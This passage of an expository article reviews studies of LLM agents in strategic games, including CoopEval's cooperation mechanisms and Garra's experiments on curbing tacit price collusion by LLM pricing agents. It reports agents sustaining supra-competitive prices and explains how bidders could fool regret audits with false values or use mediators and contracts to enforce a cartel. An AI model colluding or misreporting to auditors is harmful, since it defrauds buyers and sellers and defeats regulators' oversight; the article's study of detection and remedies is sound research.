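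The mediator's success is harder to explain by self-interest. When both drivers are advised to swerve, each gains by disobeying if they expect the other to obey. People in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment largely ignored advice of this kind. The models may have followed the mediator's advice because it came from a respected expert and in effect gave them the answer. If so, anyone who could pose as a mediator could also steer them towards a bad outcome.

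### Mechanisms that change the incentives

*CoopEval* compares mechanisms that change which actions are in an agent's interest. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four games in which self-interest undermines cooperation, including a prisoner's dilemma but not chicken. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

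| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After the better earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with a record of each one's past moves | 0.32 | – |
| The same, with records of the partners' partners too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator that acts for the players | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation was the least effective mechanism. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record, and longer records made things worse. Pressure to earn more strengthened cooperation under the other mechanisms but weakened it when there was no mechanism. The models most often cited their own payoff and equilibrium play as reasons, so these results apply more directly to self-interested agents than the results from the added sentences do.

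The mediator in *CoopEval* can do more than give advice. Its plan is public, and players can let it move for them. In chicken, the mediator could plan to swerve for both drivers if both delegate, and to play the mixed equilibrium for a driver who delegates alone. A driver who refused would then average 4.67 whatever it did, so both do better by delegating and getting 6 each. Advice alone cannot give them more than 5.25 each.

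A contract could achieve the same result by making a driver who goes straight pay 2 to one who swerves. Going straight against a swerving driver then earns 5 instead of 7, and swerving against one who goes straight earns 4 instead of 2. Swerving is now better whatever the other driver does, so both drivers swerve and nobody has to pay.

*CoopEval* gives a general theorem behind these examples. If some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium, a suitable mediator or contract can make that outcome an equilibrium, and so can repeated play if the game is likely enough to continue. Bad equilibria remain because everyone can still refuse to take part. In the experiments, the models wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts, then voted on them. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, although GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B often failed to delegate to the mediator when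 they should have.

### Lowering prices among pricing agents

In markets, designers often want to stop agents from cooperating instead. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' two-seller experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested three remedies. One was a warning in the prompt that somebody was monitoring the market. Another deducted damages from the sellers' profits, and the last added a third seller that set prices at random around the old competitive level of 1.47. The table gives average prices over the last 50 of 300 rounds, with seven runs for each prompt and remedy.

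| Remedy | Price with the first prompt | Price with the second prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The warning helped, but with the first prompt six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. With damages, only three did. Each round, seller $i$ saw a profit of

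$$\pi_{i,t}-\phi_t X_{i,t}$$

Here $\pi_{i,t}$ is its actual profit, $X_{i,t}$ is a running total of its past overcharging, and $\phi_t$ is the chance of detection, which depends on how far average prices exceed the competitive level. The agents didn't know this formula. With the first prompt, the deductions averaged less than 5 per cent of profit in the final rounds. Garra took the idea from a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine doesn't affect it.

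A real regulator would have trouble copying this scheme, because it would need to know the sellers' costs and demand to calculate the competitive price. If it set that price too low, it would punish honest sellers.

The third seller had the largest effect, although it wasn't trying to undercut anyone. It pushed prices below even the new competitive level, so the other two sellers were giving up profit. The random rival may have confused them rather than made them more competitive. A real entrant would also have to stay in business at those prices. Garra tested one model with seven runs per condition and calls the findings exploratory. The size of each effect could easily change with another model.

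### Training agents to care about others

A developer could instead train agents to give some weight to other players' payoffs. Suppose a driver maximises its own payoff plus a fraction $w$ of the other driver's. Against a driver who swerves, going straight is worth $7+2w$ and swerving is worth $6+6w$, so swerving is better once $w$ exceeds 1/4. Against a driver who goes straight, swerving is better for any $w$. Two drivers with $w$ above 1/4 therefore always swerve and get 6 each. But a self-interested opponent can go straight every time against such a driver, getting 7 while the considerate driver gets 2.

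Agents that cooperated too readily did badly in *CoopEval*. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and scored −0.13, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. Its written reasoning suggests confusion more than kindness, since it sometimes identified the best action and then chose at random to stay unpredictable. Other models profited from its cooperation whatever the reason. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous and averaged 0.56, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated.

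In an auction, bidders who care about each other's payoffs can end up colluding. If two bidders value an item at 1 and both bid 0.05, each earns 0.475 on average. If one raises its bid to 0.10, it gains 0.425 and its rival loses 0.475. A bidder that puts a weight of 0.9 on its rival's payoff counts that loss as 0.4275, which exceeds the gain, so it keeps its bid at 0.05.

If the bidder gives the seller's payoff the same weight as the other players' payoffs, the seller's gain of 0.05 is enough to make it raise its bid. The total payoff in this auction is always 1, so a bidder that gives everyone else's payoff an equal weight below 1 makes the same choices as a selfish one. It therefore matters to a developer whether an agent cares about people outside the game as well as the other players.

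### Auditing an algorithm's records

Regulators can look for collusion in an algorithm's records without reading its code. Garra cites Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) on such audits. To calculate a bidder's regret in a first-price auction, an auditor needs to know the bidder's value, its bids and the lowest bid that would have won each round. If bids come in steps of 0.05, two bidders who value an item at 1 and keep tying at 0.30 each have a regret of 0.30 per round. Such regret means something is wrong, but the auditor can't tell from it whether the cause is collusion or poor learning.

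Passing this test proves much less, because bidders with no regret can still leave the seller with only 26 per cent of the item's value. A stricter test, for swap regret, would detect that pattern.

An auditor could also check whether a seller keeps using empirically dominated prices. Nisan and Zerah consider playing dominated actions a clear sign of either careless optimisation or long-term cooperation. But the records cover only the past, and a seller can change its algorithm after the audit.

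Bidders can defeat any of these tests by reporting a false value. If the two bidders tied at 0.30 claim that the item is worth only 0.35 to them, each appears to earn 0.025 a round and to have no regret, because a bid of 0.35 would appear to earn nothing. Even with true values, audits can miss collusion in second-price auctions. If one bidder values the item at 1 and bids 1, while another values it at 0.5 and bids 0, neither could have earned more against the other's bid, but the seller receives nothing instead of 0.5. The bidding records would look the same whether the second bidder took a bribe or simply gave up.

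Regret audits also make sense only where competition is the goal. In chicken, two drivers who always swerve would fail the audit, while a pair in which the same driver always yields would pass.

### The same tools can serve a cartel

*CoopEval*'s theorem applies to any game, but it covers only the players' payoffs. In a first-price auction where the seller isn't a player, every player prefers an outcome with low bids to the equilibrium. Suppose two bidders value an item at 1 and would otherwise tie at 0.95, earning 0.025 each. A mediator could use the same kind of plan that gets two drivers to swerve, promising to bid 0.05 for both if both delegate and 0.95 for the one who delegates if the other refuses. Each bidder then earns 0.475 if both delegate, and refusing earns at most 0.025.

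Restricting what agents can say to each other gives only partial protection. Drivers need very little information to avoid a crash, since a shared coin toss is enough to decide who goes first. Bidders could use the same coin toss to decide whose turn it is to win. Some of Agrawal and colleagues' sellers still signalled when messages were limited to five characters.

But a coin toss alone works better for drivers than for bidders in a first-price auction. A driver told to yield obeys without any threat, because disobeying would cause a crash. A bidder told to lose could profit by slightly outbidding the chosen winner, so the cartel must be able to punish or pay its members. Feldman and colleagues showed that when values are fixed and known, no system of advice that bidders willingly follow can push the seller's revenue in a single first-price auction below the second-highest value. Binding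 contracts, side payments and mediators that bid for their clients can push it lower, because they make collusion enforceable.

In first-price auctions, a designer could therefore allow coordinators that only advise, and forbid those that bind competing bidders or move money between them. Second-price auctions need stricter limits, because a bidder told to lose to a high bid has nothing to gain by disobeying. Repeated auctions also need them, because bidders who remember past rounds can punish each other without a contract. This line may already be hard to draw in advertising markets where, as Fu and Lin point out, the platforms that bid for advertisers could in principle coordinate the bids of different clients.

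Another safeguard is to give the people who would lose money from collusion a say in the agreement. In *CoopEval*, only the players vote on a mediator or contract. If the seller also had a veto, the bidders could still agree on who takes which of two identical items, but only at a price the seller would accept.
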